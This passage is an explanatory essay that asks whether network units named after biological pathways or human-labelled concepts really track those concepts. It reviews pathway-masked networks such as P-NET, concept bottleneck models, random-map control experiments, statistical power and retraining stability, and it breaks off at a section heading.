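# Do network units named after human concepts carry the meaning of their names?

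## How a human label gets attached to a unit in a network

A neural network turns numbers into a prediction by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic. In most networks, nobody chooses a meaning for the intermediate numbers. Some designers do, giving each intermediate position a human name, such as "DNA repair" in a model that classifies tumours, "bone spur" in a model that grades knee x-rays, or "black wings" in a model that identifies birds. The names make the network look readable. When a doctor asks why the model predicted severe arthritis, a colleague can cite a high value at the position named "bone spur" as the reason. That is a good reason only if the position behaves as its name suggests, which naming it does not guarantee.

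Engineers call these positions hidden units because they lie between the input and the output. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed curve to produce a number called its activation. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activation varies with the patient or photograph being processed. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's predictions with known answers, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

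A named unit is a hidden unit that the designer has named after a human concept. The name is stored in a list beside the unit's index and does not affect the network's calculations, so whether the unit carries the name's meaning depends on what else the designer did. Designers of pathway models restrict which inputs can reach the unit. Designers of concept models train the unit on examples that people have labelled, and some now use labels from another AI model instead.

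### Names from the wiring

A gene encodes a product, usually a protein, that does some job in the cell. A pathway is a set of genes or proteins that biologists have recorded as working together in one process, such as repairing damaged DNA. Two public databases supply many of the names. Li, Milacic and colleagues (2026), in *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase*, liken the first, Reactome, to a searchable textbook of human molecular physiology. It held 2,825 pathways and 11,630 gene products in September 2025, according to *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025). The second, the Gene Ontology, is a hierarchy of terms for what gene products do, where in the cell they do it, and which larger processes they contribute to. It contains 39,906 terms, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025).

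Neither is finished. Reactome covers only a fraction of human molecular physiology, as Ragueneau and colleagues acknowledge, and the Gene Ontology's curators withdrew 4,173 terms and added 768 over three years. A network from 2022 may well contain units named after terms that curators have since withdrawn.

A pathway-constrained network takes both its units and its connections from such a database. The literature also calls these networks biologically informed or visible, among other things: Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on them and found no standard terminology. A well-known case is P-NET, which Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built to tell primary prostate cancers from ones that have spread. Each of its layers computes

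h = s((M ⊙ W)x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights, b the list of biases, s the fixed curve and h the list of activations going out. M is the mask, a table of the same shape as W with a 1 wherever Reactome lists a connection and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so every weight without a Reactome connection becomes zero. The mask stays fixed while training updates only the weights and biases, as *Biochemically Constrained Multi‐Omics Integration Reveals Protein–Metabolite Dependencies Across Diseases* explains for a more recent network of this type. The mask leaves P-NET with about 71,000 weights, while a network with the same units and no mask would have more than 270 million.

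A 1 in the mask allows a connection, but training determines how much the network uses it. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, connected two units if a database had recorded a regulatory relationship between the two proteins in any biological context, and relied on training to find the relationships that matter in the cells being studied. Their network separated stimulated from unstimulated immune cells with a median AUC of 0.984. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Unmasked networks with the same number of units did about as well, so the mask reduced accuracy little, if at all. This result gives the biological map less support than it seems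 to, because networks with random connections often predict about as well, as Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found for prostate cancer in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*.

The wiring guarantees that a unit's activation can depend only on genes with a route to it. In Fortelny and Bock's network, most hidden units had routes from only a small fraction of the inputs. The wiring does not determine what value a unit should take.

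A network small enough to work by hand makes the gap visible. Take three genes, A, B and C, and suppose the database lists A and B under DNA repair, and B and C under cell death. The mask then has one row for each pathway:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell death | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each gene's input is 1 if the gene is mutated and 0 if it is not. Suppose training produces weights of 0.8 and −0.5 from A and B into the DNA repair unit, and 0.4 and 1.0 from B and C into the cell death unit, with all biases at zero. For a tumour with mutations in A and B, the first unit receives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the second receives 0.4. P-NET's hidden layers apply tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, giving activations of 0.29 and 0.38. An output unit multiplies these by 2 and −1 and adds the results to get 0.20, which the logistic function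 converts into a 55% probability that the cancer has spread.

If we reverse the signs of both weights entering the DNA repair unit and of the one leaving it, the activation becomes −0.29 and the outgoing weight becomes −2. Their product is still 0.58, so the prediction is still 55%. The two networks also agree on every other possible tumour, so no amount of patient data could favour one over the other. But someone who reads the activation as the state of DNA repair will find repair raised in the first network and lowered in the second.

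P-NET is trained only to predict whether each of 1,013 patients had a primary or a metastatic cancer. Its designers also attached a small predictor to every hidden layer, which pushes each layer to predict metastasis by itself. No term in the loss pushes a unit to track the process it is named after, so a DNA repair unit need not go up when DNA repair does. Elmarakeby and colleagues interpret the units through importance scores, which measure how much each unit contributes to the predictions. They take the score's absolute value and note that the activation behind a high score may be positive or negative.

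Other teams interpret the activations themselves. In *Modeling transcriptomic age using knowledge-primed artificial neural networks*, Holzscheck, Falckenhayn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict age from gene expression in skin samples from people aged 30 to 89. The network had one final unit for each of 50 pathways, and they interpreted each unit as the "aging state" of its pathway. It was slightly less accurate than an unconstrained network, with a median error of 4.7 years against 4.4. But because the network was trained to predict age, an activation that rises with age shows that the genes feeding into it help to predict age. Inferring the condition of the pathway from that activation requires a further argument.

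### Names from labelled examples

The second method supplies the missing target. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a network first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts its answer from that list. The concept encoder g converts an input x into k numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor f receives only those k numbers, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Every training example has an answer y and a human-supplied value for each concept. One of their data sets had 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing as concepts and the severity of arthritis as the answer. Another had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

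There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, while f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined loss:

Σᵢ [ task loss( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

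The index i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts, and cᵢⱼ is the true value of concept j in example i. The number λ sets how much a concept error costs relative to a wrong answer. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network whose units have names and no reason to deserve them. As λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues settled on 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, and measured these errors on images the models had not seen:

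| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Wrong species, birds | Error in severity grade, x-rays (scale 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predictions of an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy on x-rays. On birds it lowers accuracy by several points, and joint training recovers most of the loss because it can shift the concept units towards whatever helps to identify the species. Independent training cannot shift them in this way, and according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), it produces the strongest alignment between units and human meaning. Its weakness is that the label predictor learns from true concept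 values but in use receives predicted ones, which contain errors.

Training units on human labels brings their outputs closer to the concepts they are named after. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, the concept units were wrong about 3% of the time. Simple linear readouts trained to recover the same concepts from inside an ordinary network had an error of 9%.

A unit can only learn the concept in its labels, which may differ a little from the concept in its name. The bird attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote by species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The target for the "black wings" unit is therefore closer to "belongs to a species that mostly has black wings", and a photograph of such a bird counts as a positive example even when its wings are out of sight.

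The concept values that g passes to f can be soft or hard. Soft concepts, as defined in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), are real numbers between 0 and 1, such as 0.73. Hard concepts are either 0 or 1. Soft values usually improve accuracy, partly because they allow leakage, in which a concept unit carries information that the concept's true value does not contain. In one test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a joint model with a single concept unit predicted the answer far better than a model that received that concept's true value. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists hard concepts and separate training of g and f among the remedies for leakage.

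The bottleneck lets a person intervene on a unit by setting it to a chosen value by hand and observing how the prediction changes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set the bone spur unit to "absent" and rerun the label predictor. Koh and colleagues specify that this changes a value inside the model, and they make no claim about the knee. Correcting the swelling unit can improve the prediction even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

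The sequential and joint bird models pass on raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so correcting a unit requires a convention for which scores mean "yes" and "no". The team used the 95th percentile of the unit's own training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

The problem is worse for pathway units, because they have no true values on which to base a convention. Setting the DNA repair unit to 1 raises the probability of spread from 55% to 83% in the three-gene network above, but lowers it to 8% in that network's mirror image.

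### Names from a second model

Concept labels are expensive, especially when only a specialist can provide them. A vision-language model, a network trained on pictures paired with text, is a cheaper source. It converts a picture into a list of numbers, v, and a phrase into a list of the same length, t. Training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, v·t / (|v||t|), which is largest when they point in the same direction. A designer who writes "black wings" and "hooked beak" gets a score for each phrase on every photograph. The scores can serve directly as the concept activations, or they can replace human labels as targets for the encoder g.

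The architecture and training options are the same as before, but no person looks at the bird to label it. Instead, the "black wings" unit learns to match another network's response to the phrase "black wings". That response could depend on anything that tended to accompany the phrase in the training data, including the general look of a crow. A unit that matches the response perfectly also reproduces any such errors.

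Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that methods of this kind work only if someone can put the concept into words and the general-purpose model can handle the subject matter. Specialised tasks often meet neither condition. He also points out that models without human labels still tend to predict less accurately than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists of concepts leave out information the task needs.

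### McDermott's objection

Long before these networks existed, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that a name can take the place of an argument. His 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" criticized programmers for giving procedures and data structures names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his verdict that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the person most likely to be misled is the researcher. McDermott proposed renaming a program's main loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carries out some part of understanding.

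*Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents happiness by linking a symbol HAPPINESS to a symbol STATE-OF-MIND. The essay points out that "if you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." With meaningless symbols in their place, nobody could work out whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, because nothing else in it held the meaning.

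Named units do better on this test than the programs of 1976 did, and how much better depends on how they got their names. If we rename a pathway unit G0034, its row in the mask still lists its genes, so a biologist with access to Reactome could restore the name. But the biologist would be reading the wiring, which the designer copied from Reactome, and not the unit's activations. If we rename the "bone spur" unit of a well-trained concept bottleneck model, a radiologist could recover the name from the unit's behaviour alone, by comparing its activations with a stack of x-rays. That is an achievement, but it still falls short of what people want from the name, because the unit may also respond to things other than bone spurs, and the label predictor may not use it sensibly.

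### Four requirements

Anyone who relies on a unit's name has to show that the unit meets four conditions. The first is tracking, which means that the unit's activation is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The second is exclusivity, which means that the unit carries nothing else. The third is use, which means that later layers treat the unit as that concept, so changing its value changes the prediction as a change in the concept should. The fourth is stability, which means that training the network again from different random starting weights gives the same result.

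Exclusivity is the hardest of these to put into a formula. The usual tool is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. Espinosa Zarlenga writes one kind of violation of exclusivity as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), which means that the unit's value Ĉ contains more information about the answer Y than the concept's true value C does.

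None of the three naming methods aims at all four properties. A mask limits where a unit's information can come from, which partly helps with exclusivity but doesn't ensure the rest. Training on human labels targets tracking, and independent training also fits the label predictor to the relationship between the true concept values and the answer. Training on similarity scores targets tracking too, but uses another model's output as the standard. None of the three methods provides for stability, so some teams add a step for it. Fortelny and Bock randomly switched off hidden units during training to make the weights more consistent between runs, and Holzscheck and colleagues combined ten separately trained networks into one.

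Changing a model can also make a unit do worse on use without changing how well it tracks its concept. In their x-ray experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced the label predictor, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer. In models with independent or sequential training, this leaves the concept encoder unchanged, so the "bone spur" unit kept the same activations and tracked its concept equally well. The accuracy of the severity grades was also similar when nobody intervened. But when the team set the concept units to their true values, the predictions improved less than they had with the three-layer predictor. Koh and colleagues could not explain why, and concept accuracy could not have revealed the difference because it was the same in both models.

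## Replacing the real pathway map with a random one

A pathway unit gets its name from the genes connected to it. If those connections guide what the network learns, randomizing them should make its predictions worse. The random-map control tests this by replacing the database's connections with random ones and retraining the network with the same architecture, data and training procedure. The original and randomized networks are then compared on patients not used to train either one.

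For a fair comparison, both networks need the same sparsity, which is the share of possible connections that the mask removes. Pathway maps usually remove more than 97%. A network with fewer weights is less able to memorise its training examples. Memorisation is a real risk with data such as P-NET's, which has more than 27,000 input values for each of about 1,000 patients. A pathway map might therefore raise accuracy merely because it removes connections, regardless of whether the ones it keeps reflect real biology.

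A comparison with an unmasked network cannot separate these two effects. One example is PINNet, a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from gene expression. According to Selby and colleagues, its developers found that versions wired from the Gene Ontology and from KEGG, another pathway database, outperformed networks without biological knowledge. But in *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) rewired PINNet at random, keeping its sparsity, and got an average AUC of 0.974, the same as with the real map.

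### Fifteen models with random wiring

PINNet was one of 15 models in that test. The team began with 20 published pathway models but had to drop two that lacked public code and three that lacked usable data. The remaining models perform tasks such as predicting how long cancer patients survive and how cells respond to drugs.

To randomize a model, Caranzano and colleagues shuffle the 1s in its gene-to-pathway table, which in networks like P-NET is the mask. The condition is that every pathway keeps its number of genes:

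Σᵢ a′ᵢⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ for every pathway j

Here aᵢⱼ is the entry for gene i and pathway j, a′ᵢⱼ is the same entry after shuffling, and every table that meets the condition is equally likely. In the three-gene network of the previous section, DNA repair and cell death would each keep two genes. Each pathway has three possible pairs of genes, so there are nine possible maps, including the original.

Shuffling preserves the number of genes per pathway but not the number of pathways per gene. In the map for PathDNN, a model of drug sensitivity, the average gene belongs to 8.4 pathways but the median gene to only 3, because a few hub genes belong to a great many. Shuffling moves nearly every gene's count towards the average. The random map therefore removes the hub genes' high counts as well as the biological groupings, and a change in accuracy could come from either. A stricter control would preserve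 both the number of genes per pathway and the number of pathways per gene.

For each model the team drew 20 random splits of the data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They reused the developers' training settings where these were available. Otherwise they tuned the settings on the network with the real map and gave the same ones to its random counterpart, which if anything favours the real map. These are five of the results:

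| Model and task | Measure | Real map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET, primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.896 ± 0.024 |
| BINN, disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 ± 0.023 | 0.958 ± 0.016 |
| DeepKEGG, return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 ± 0.088 | 0.897 ± 0.090 |
| MPVNN, cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 ± 0.081 | 0.645 ± 0.086 |
| PathDNN, drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 ± 0.007 | 0.806 ± 0.007 |

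The ± figures are standard deviations. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival, and R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. For P-NET and BINN, the table shows the result of shuffling only the links from genes to pathways. Shuffling the links between pathways as well lowers the scores to 0.892 for P-NET and 0.937 for BINN.

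DeepKEGG, MPVNN and PathDNN did significantly better with random maps than with the real pathway map. The team found no significant difference in the other 12 models.

The three wins for random wiring deserve less weight than the absence of wins for the real map. In DeepKEGG, which covers six cancers, nearly all of the random map's advantage comes from bladder cancer, where it raises the AUC from 0.951 to 0.973. Across the other five cancers, the two maps differ by about 0.001. MPVNN's results vary widely by cancer. Its random version scores 0.746 against the real map's 0.651 on colorectal cancer, but 0.598 against 0.710 on liver cancer. MPVNN's wiring also follows the signals inside a single pathway, so shuffling it tests the order of genes within that pathway, not whether units named after different pathways carry the meaning of their names.

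A single random map might also happen to be a good one. To check this, the team generated 30 further random maps for five models (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and trained each 20 times. The first random map was typical for all five models. However, the check did not include MPVNN or PathDNN, and it tested DeepKEGG on liver cancer, where the real map and the first random map had scored almost the same. The claim that random wiring is sometimes better than the real wiring therefore still rests on one random map per model.

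### What twenty runs could miss

"No significant difference" can mean that two things are equal or that the test was too weak to tell them apart. The averages and deviations for P-NET allow a rough calculation. The gap is 0.003 in favour of the real map. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.021²/20 + 0.024²/20) ≈ 0.007

and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.011 to 0.017. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true benefit of the real map would have to be nearly three standard errors, or about 0.02. Twenty runs would therefore miss a benefit of 0.02 one time in five and a benefit of 0.01 about three times in four. With an AUC of 0.9, a gain of 0.02 would close a fifth of the distance to perfect prediction, so this is not a trivial amount to miss.

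The true detectable benefit could be lower or higher than 0.02. One of the team's significance tests compares the two networks split by split, which removes some of the random variation between splits. If the two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across splits, the detectable benefit falls to about 0.015. But all 20 splits reuse the same 1,011 patients, so the runs are not independent. A common correction for overlapping splits multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 20 × 0.2/0.8), or about 2.4, which would raise the detectable benefit from 0.02 to 0.05.

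To show that two maps perform equally well, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. On the simple calculation, P-NET's real and random maps can be shown to perform equally to within 0.02, but not to within 0.01. Caranzano and colleagues write that the random versions performed equally well, but they tested only for differences.

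The 15 models differ widely in how large a benefit their null results can rule out. PASNet, which separates long-term from short-term survivors of cancer, has an AUC of 0.600 with the real map and 0.608 with a random one, with deviations of more than 0.06. By the same calculation, its 20 runs could miss a benefit of 0.06. PASNet is also close to guessing even with the real map, so there is little biological signal for a random map to remove. PathDNN is at the other extreme. It has almost 200,000 examples, and its runs could detect a difference of about 0.006. Its real map performed 0.005 worse than the random one.

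Together, the 15 results are stronger evidence than any one of them. If real maps usually gave a benefit too small for each test to confirm, they should still have a slightly higher average than random maps in most models. The real map has the higher average in only four models (P-NET, PathGNN, AUTOSurv and a multi-scale network). The random map has the higher average in seven, two are tied, and in BINN and Pathformer the order depends on which links the team shuffled. A benefit that is both common and large enough to matter therefore seems unlikely, although real maps could still help on particular tasks.

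It also leaves open what would happen with more data. Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, trained networks to predict inflammatory bowel disease from people's genes. Their pathway network outperformed a simple additive model only when trained on at least about 3,000 people. With 1,000, it would have wrongly appeared to add nothing. Most of the 15 models have fewer than 1,100 examples, so more data might reveal a benefit of the real map, though PathDNN shows that plenty of data does not guarantee one.

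### How much sparsity explains

The title of *Sparsity is All You Need* suggests that pathway maps help because they remove connections, and that it hardly matters which ones. The equal scores fit this idea, but they show only that the map's biological content adds little. Showing that sparsity helps also requires comparing the sparse networks with denser ones.

Caranzano and colleagues varied the sparsity of five models by removing between 60% and 99% of the connections at random. For this test they did not require each pathway to keep its number of genes. Accuracy did not peak near the pathway level, although a peak there would be expected if the databases had happened on an ideal degree of sparsity. In BINN and DeepKEGG other levels did significantly better, and in the remaining three models the pathway level was about as good as the best. The team compared the levels on the test data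 itself, which overstates the accuracy of the best-scoring level. They recommend using separate validation data to choose a sparsity level for real use.

The bowel disease study supports the sparsity explanation more directly. A network with one layer of KEGG pathways and 25,503 weights reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.743 for a fully connected network with 6.5 million weights. The KEGG wiring did not outperform random wiring with the same number of connections. A network with no pathway layer, which connected each gene straight to the output, achieved most of the same gain, with an AUC of 0.753.

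Another possibility is that most of the accuracy comes from a few very informative genes. Any map that connects those genes to the output would then do well, hiding the value of the real groupings. Caranzano and colleagues tested this by removing the most informative inputs in stages and retraining both versions. Accuracy fell in both, and the difference between them was not significant at any stage.

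They suggest several other reasons why real maps might not help. Databases omit many genes, including some that matter for the disease, and describe pathways as fixed, while diseased cells may rearrange them. A unit may also combine several unrelated signals, whatever genes its designer connected to it. Only this last possibility would directly undermine a unit's name, since a unit that mixes signals fails the exclusivity requirement. We cannot tell from the accuracy scores which of these reasons is right.

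### Where the real map did better

Lin and Lichtarge report the clearest advantage for a real map in *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies* (2021). Their network, BioVNN, predicts whether a cancer cell line depends on a given gene to grow, using the cell line's gene expression and the gene's identity. Its 1,425 pathway modules follow the Reactome hierarchy. As a control, they shuffled the links between genes and pathways and the links among pathways.

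| Network | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Real Reactome map | 0.883 | 0.754 |
| Fully connected | 0.879 | 0.740 |
| Shuffled map | 0.845 | 0.688 |

The second measure summarises what share of the model's positive predictions are correct as it flags more cases. The real map beats the shuffled one by 0.038 in AUC, almost twice the smallest difference that the simple calculation for P-NET gives as detectable. The result also held on 142 cell lines added to the database after the training data was released. Each version had five trained copies, and the reported p-value of less than 0.008 is possible only if every copy with the real map beat every copy with the shuffled one.

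These figures contradict the sparsity explanation, at least for this task. The shuffled network is as sparse as BioVNN but does clearly worse than the fully connected network. BioVNN, whose connections follow Reactome, does no worse than the fully connected network, which has 193 times as many weights. The fully connected network also seems to have learned some of Reactome's groupings without being given them. When Lin and Lichtarge sorted its first-layer weights into 826 groups of genes, 353 of the groups overlapped significantly with a Reactome pathway.

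BioVNN uses pathway knowledge to select its inputs as well as to set its wiring, which may explain why its result disagrees with those of the patient models. For each gene it makes a prediction about, it keeps the expression values of up to about 100 genes that share a pathway with that gene, starting from the smallest pathways, and blanks out the rest. A control that shuffles the wiring but keeps this filter scatters the selected genes across unrelated units, and one that shuffles the filter too removes information about which genes are relevant, so either control tests more than the wiring. The task may also favour a real map, since whether a cell needs a particular gene plausibly depends on the genes that work with it, while a tumour's stage can show up in thousands of genes at once.

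The results on P-NET conflict directly. *Reusability report* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly sparsified networks performed clearly worse than P-NET, according to Selby and colleagues' summary. Caranzano's team found a drop of only 0.003, in line with the result of Glettig and colleagues mentioned earlier. The choice of random map could explain some of this difference. Real pathways range from a few genes to hundreds, and Caranzano's control keeps those sizes. A control that fixes only the total number of connections makes all pathways roughly the same size, so the network loses its small specialised units and its large general ones along with the biology.

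Another null result comes from DrugCell, a pathway network that predicts how tumour cells respond to drugs. Selby and colleagues report that its developers compared it with a black-box network of the same depth and sparsity and found broadly similar performance.

A recent result falls in between. In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues (2026) predicted scores on four cognitive tests from blood samples, using a network that links genetic variants to nearby chemical marks on the DNA, those marks to genes, and genes to pathways. Shuffling the links while keeping the network equally sparse raised the squared error mainly on two of the four tests. By absolute error, which penalises large mistakes less, some of the altered networks did slightly better than the original on three of the tests. The authors conclude that the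 real links may mainly prevent large errors.

The HINN result also gives only limited support to pathway names. HINN's links from DNA marks to genes reflect physical position, since a mark in the region that switches a gene on can affect that gene's activity. Because all the links were shuffled at once, the test cannot show whether performance fell because of changes to those links or to the links that give pathway units their names. The ten runs for each version shared one test group of 136 people, so the reported variation reflects the randomness of training but not the choice of patients.

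The studies changed different things when they randomized:

| Study | Links randomized | Held fixed | Effect of random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caranzano and colleagues | Gene to pathway; in some models also pathway to pathway | Number of genes per pathway | No difference found in 12 models, better in 3 |
| Verplaetse and colleagues | Gene to pathway | Number of connections | Real map no better |
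| Lin and Lichtarge | Gene to pathway and pathway to pathway | Matching architecture | Worse |
| *Reusability report* | P-NET's connections | Overall sparsity | Worse |
| Vashishath and colleagues | Links across all layers | Overall sparsity | Higher squared error, mainly on two of four tests |

It seems that real pathway maps rarely improve predictions about patients by much but can help on some tasks. BioVNN is good evidence that they can help. The conflict over P-NET will last until someone runs both kinds of shuffle on the same data splits.

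Some new work still omits the random-map control. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, cite the drop that Pedersen's team found as evidence that random connections clearly harm performance. They compare their own crop-breeding networks with linear models and, on simulated data, with a fully connected network. Their network outperforms the fully connected one when training examples are scarce, but this advantage disappears as examples become plentiful. A benefit from sparsity alone would produce the same pattern.

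### The same genes from either map

Developers often defend a pathway network by showing that it singles out genes already known to matter in the disease. Caranzano and colleagues checked whether this result depends on the real map by calculating an importance score for every input gene in four models, once with the real map and once with a random one.

In DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important inputs were already known to be related to tumours when the map was real, and 20 when it was random. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes scored significantly higher than other genes under both maps. For the other two models, the team compared the full rankings of inputs between the two maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN.

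The DeepKEGG counts are nearly equal, but they may not refer to the same genes. The two correlations are also hard to judge alone, since a network retrained with the *same* map may rank its genes differently too. Still, if a network with meaningless groupings also picks out known disease genes, then picking them out is not evidence that the groupings are right, although it is commonly used as such. Both networks probably pick out these genes because the genes carry information about the outcome, which training can use through whatever connections the mask allows.

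The check does not directly test pathway units, because it scores inputs. An input called TP53 measures the gene TP53 under any map, so its name stays accurate after shuffling, but a unit called "DNA repair" loses its connection to DNA repair when its genes change. The team left PathCNN out of the comparison because its explanations highlight whole pathways, and the pathways in the random version no longer corresponded to real ones.

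### What accuracy implies about a unit's name

The three-gene network shows how a random map can match a real one perfectly. In the original, the DNA repair unit reads genes A and B, and the cell death unit reads B and C. Suppose a shuffle connects DNA repair to A and C, and cell death to A and B. Training might then arrive at these weights:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
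| "DNA repair" | 0.8 | none | −0.5 | 2 |
| "Cell death" | 0.1 | 1.0 | none | −1.6 |

With three genes there are eight possible tumours, counting the one with no mutations. Both networks rank them in the same order by probability of having spread. A tumour with only A mutated comes first, followed by A and C, A and B, no mutation, all three, C alone, B alone, and B and C. Since the AUC depends only on the order, the two networks have the same AUC on any set of patients. Yet the second network's "DNA repair" unit responds to C, which the database does not list under DNA repair, and does not respond to B, which the database does list there.

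If a network with scrambled pathways predicts just as well as one with the real pathways, a developer cannot cite the real network's accuracy as evidence that its units represent pathways. Equal accuracy is also some evidence against the idea that the network succeeds *because* it models the biology, since correct groupings should then give it an advantage, especially with few patients.

A DNA repair unit in the network with the real map receives information only from repair genes, while the corresponding unit in the random network is not restricted to them. The two units can respond to completely different things even when their networks make the same predictions, so matching predictions do not show that the real network's units are meaningless. To find out what a unit responds to, someone has to examine its activations.

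Better performance with the real map would not show that the units carry the meaning of their names either. BioVNN's advantage is evidence that Reactome's groupings contain information about which genes cancer cells need, but not that each unit's value reflects the state of its pathway. The real map does not even fix the sign of a unit's value, as the mirror-image network in the previous section showed. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a 2026 paper from Caranzano's group, disputes the general assumption that the learned weights and activations of such networks reflect biological mechanisms. Kontolati and colleagues accept this point and do not treat the internal values of their own network as biological measurements.

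The random-map control is more informative when researchers apply it to the network's explanations as well as its predictions. A network with a random map still has units called "DNA repair" and "cell death", and the usual software will rank them by importance. If a biologist finds that ranking as convincing as the one from the network with the real map, the biologist's approval is not evidence for either ranking.

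## Retraining the same network and feeding it control data

A unit in a pathway network can get a high importance score because of its role in the disease, because the random starting weights happened to route the signal through it, or because the wiring favours it whatever the data. Developers usually assume the first explanation. Retraining the network from new starting weights shows how much the scores depend on those weights, and training it on artificial data shows how much they depend on the wiring.

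### Why retraining changes the scores

Fortelny and Bock showed the effect of luck in small simulated networks, where they knew which genes carried information about the outcome. They scored each hidden unit from the weights of its connections. When only one hidden unit was connected to the informative genes, the scores identified it correctly. They then connected two hidden units, A and B, to informative genes, so that either could substitute for the other. Across repeated training runs, the scores still separated A and B from the uninformative units, but the scores of A and B varied widely, and B tended to score low when A scored high (correlation −0.79).

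This happens because the prediction depends on the sum of the two contributions. If they need to add up to 2, then 1.8 from A and 0.2 from B work as well as 0.2 from A and 1.8 from B, and the starting weights determine which split the network learns. A biologist who saw only one of these networks would conclude that A drives the outcome and B hardly matters, or the reverse.

Fortelny and Bock's remedy was dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. A network that relies almost entirely on A then makes large errors whenever A is off. Suppose A and B both have the value 1, the target is t, their outgoing weights are a and b, and each unit stays on with probability q. The average squared error is

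(t − q(a + b))² + q(1 − q)(a² + b²)

The left-hand term depends only on the sum of the weights. For a given sum, the right-hand term is smallest when the weights are equal, so training now favours an even split. With dropout on the hidden units, the correlation between the scores of A and B rose from −0.79 to 0.99.

In another simulation, three hidden units each had several informative genes and three had only one, yet ordinary training gave both groups similar scores. Adding dropout on the inputs, which blanks them out at random during training, clearly separated the two groups' scores. A unit with one informative gene loses its signal whenever that gene is blanked, while a unit with several rarely loses them all.

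On real T cell data, a 10% dropout rate raised the median correlation between replicate networks from 0.737 to 0.912 and lowered the median AUC by only 0.002.

Higher dropout rates can do harm. Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*, trained 2,560 copies of a breast cancer network, 256 at each of ten dropout rates from 0 to 90%. The network compresses a tumour's molecular measurements into one activation for each of 50 pathways, then reconstructs the measurements from those activations. As dropout increased, the replicates agreed better on each pathway's activations, with a sharp rise between 70% and 80%. Beyond that point, the activations became worse at predicting cancer subtype and survival, and different pathways began to resemble one another. Stability alone is therefore a poor target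 for tuning a network, because a unit that carries the same general signal as its neighbours is easy to reproduce but has lost whatever made its name appropriate.

### Fifty more copies of P-NET

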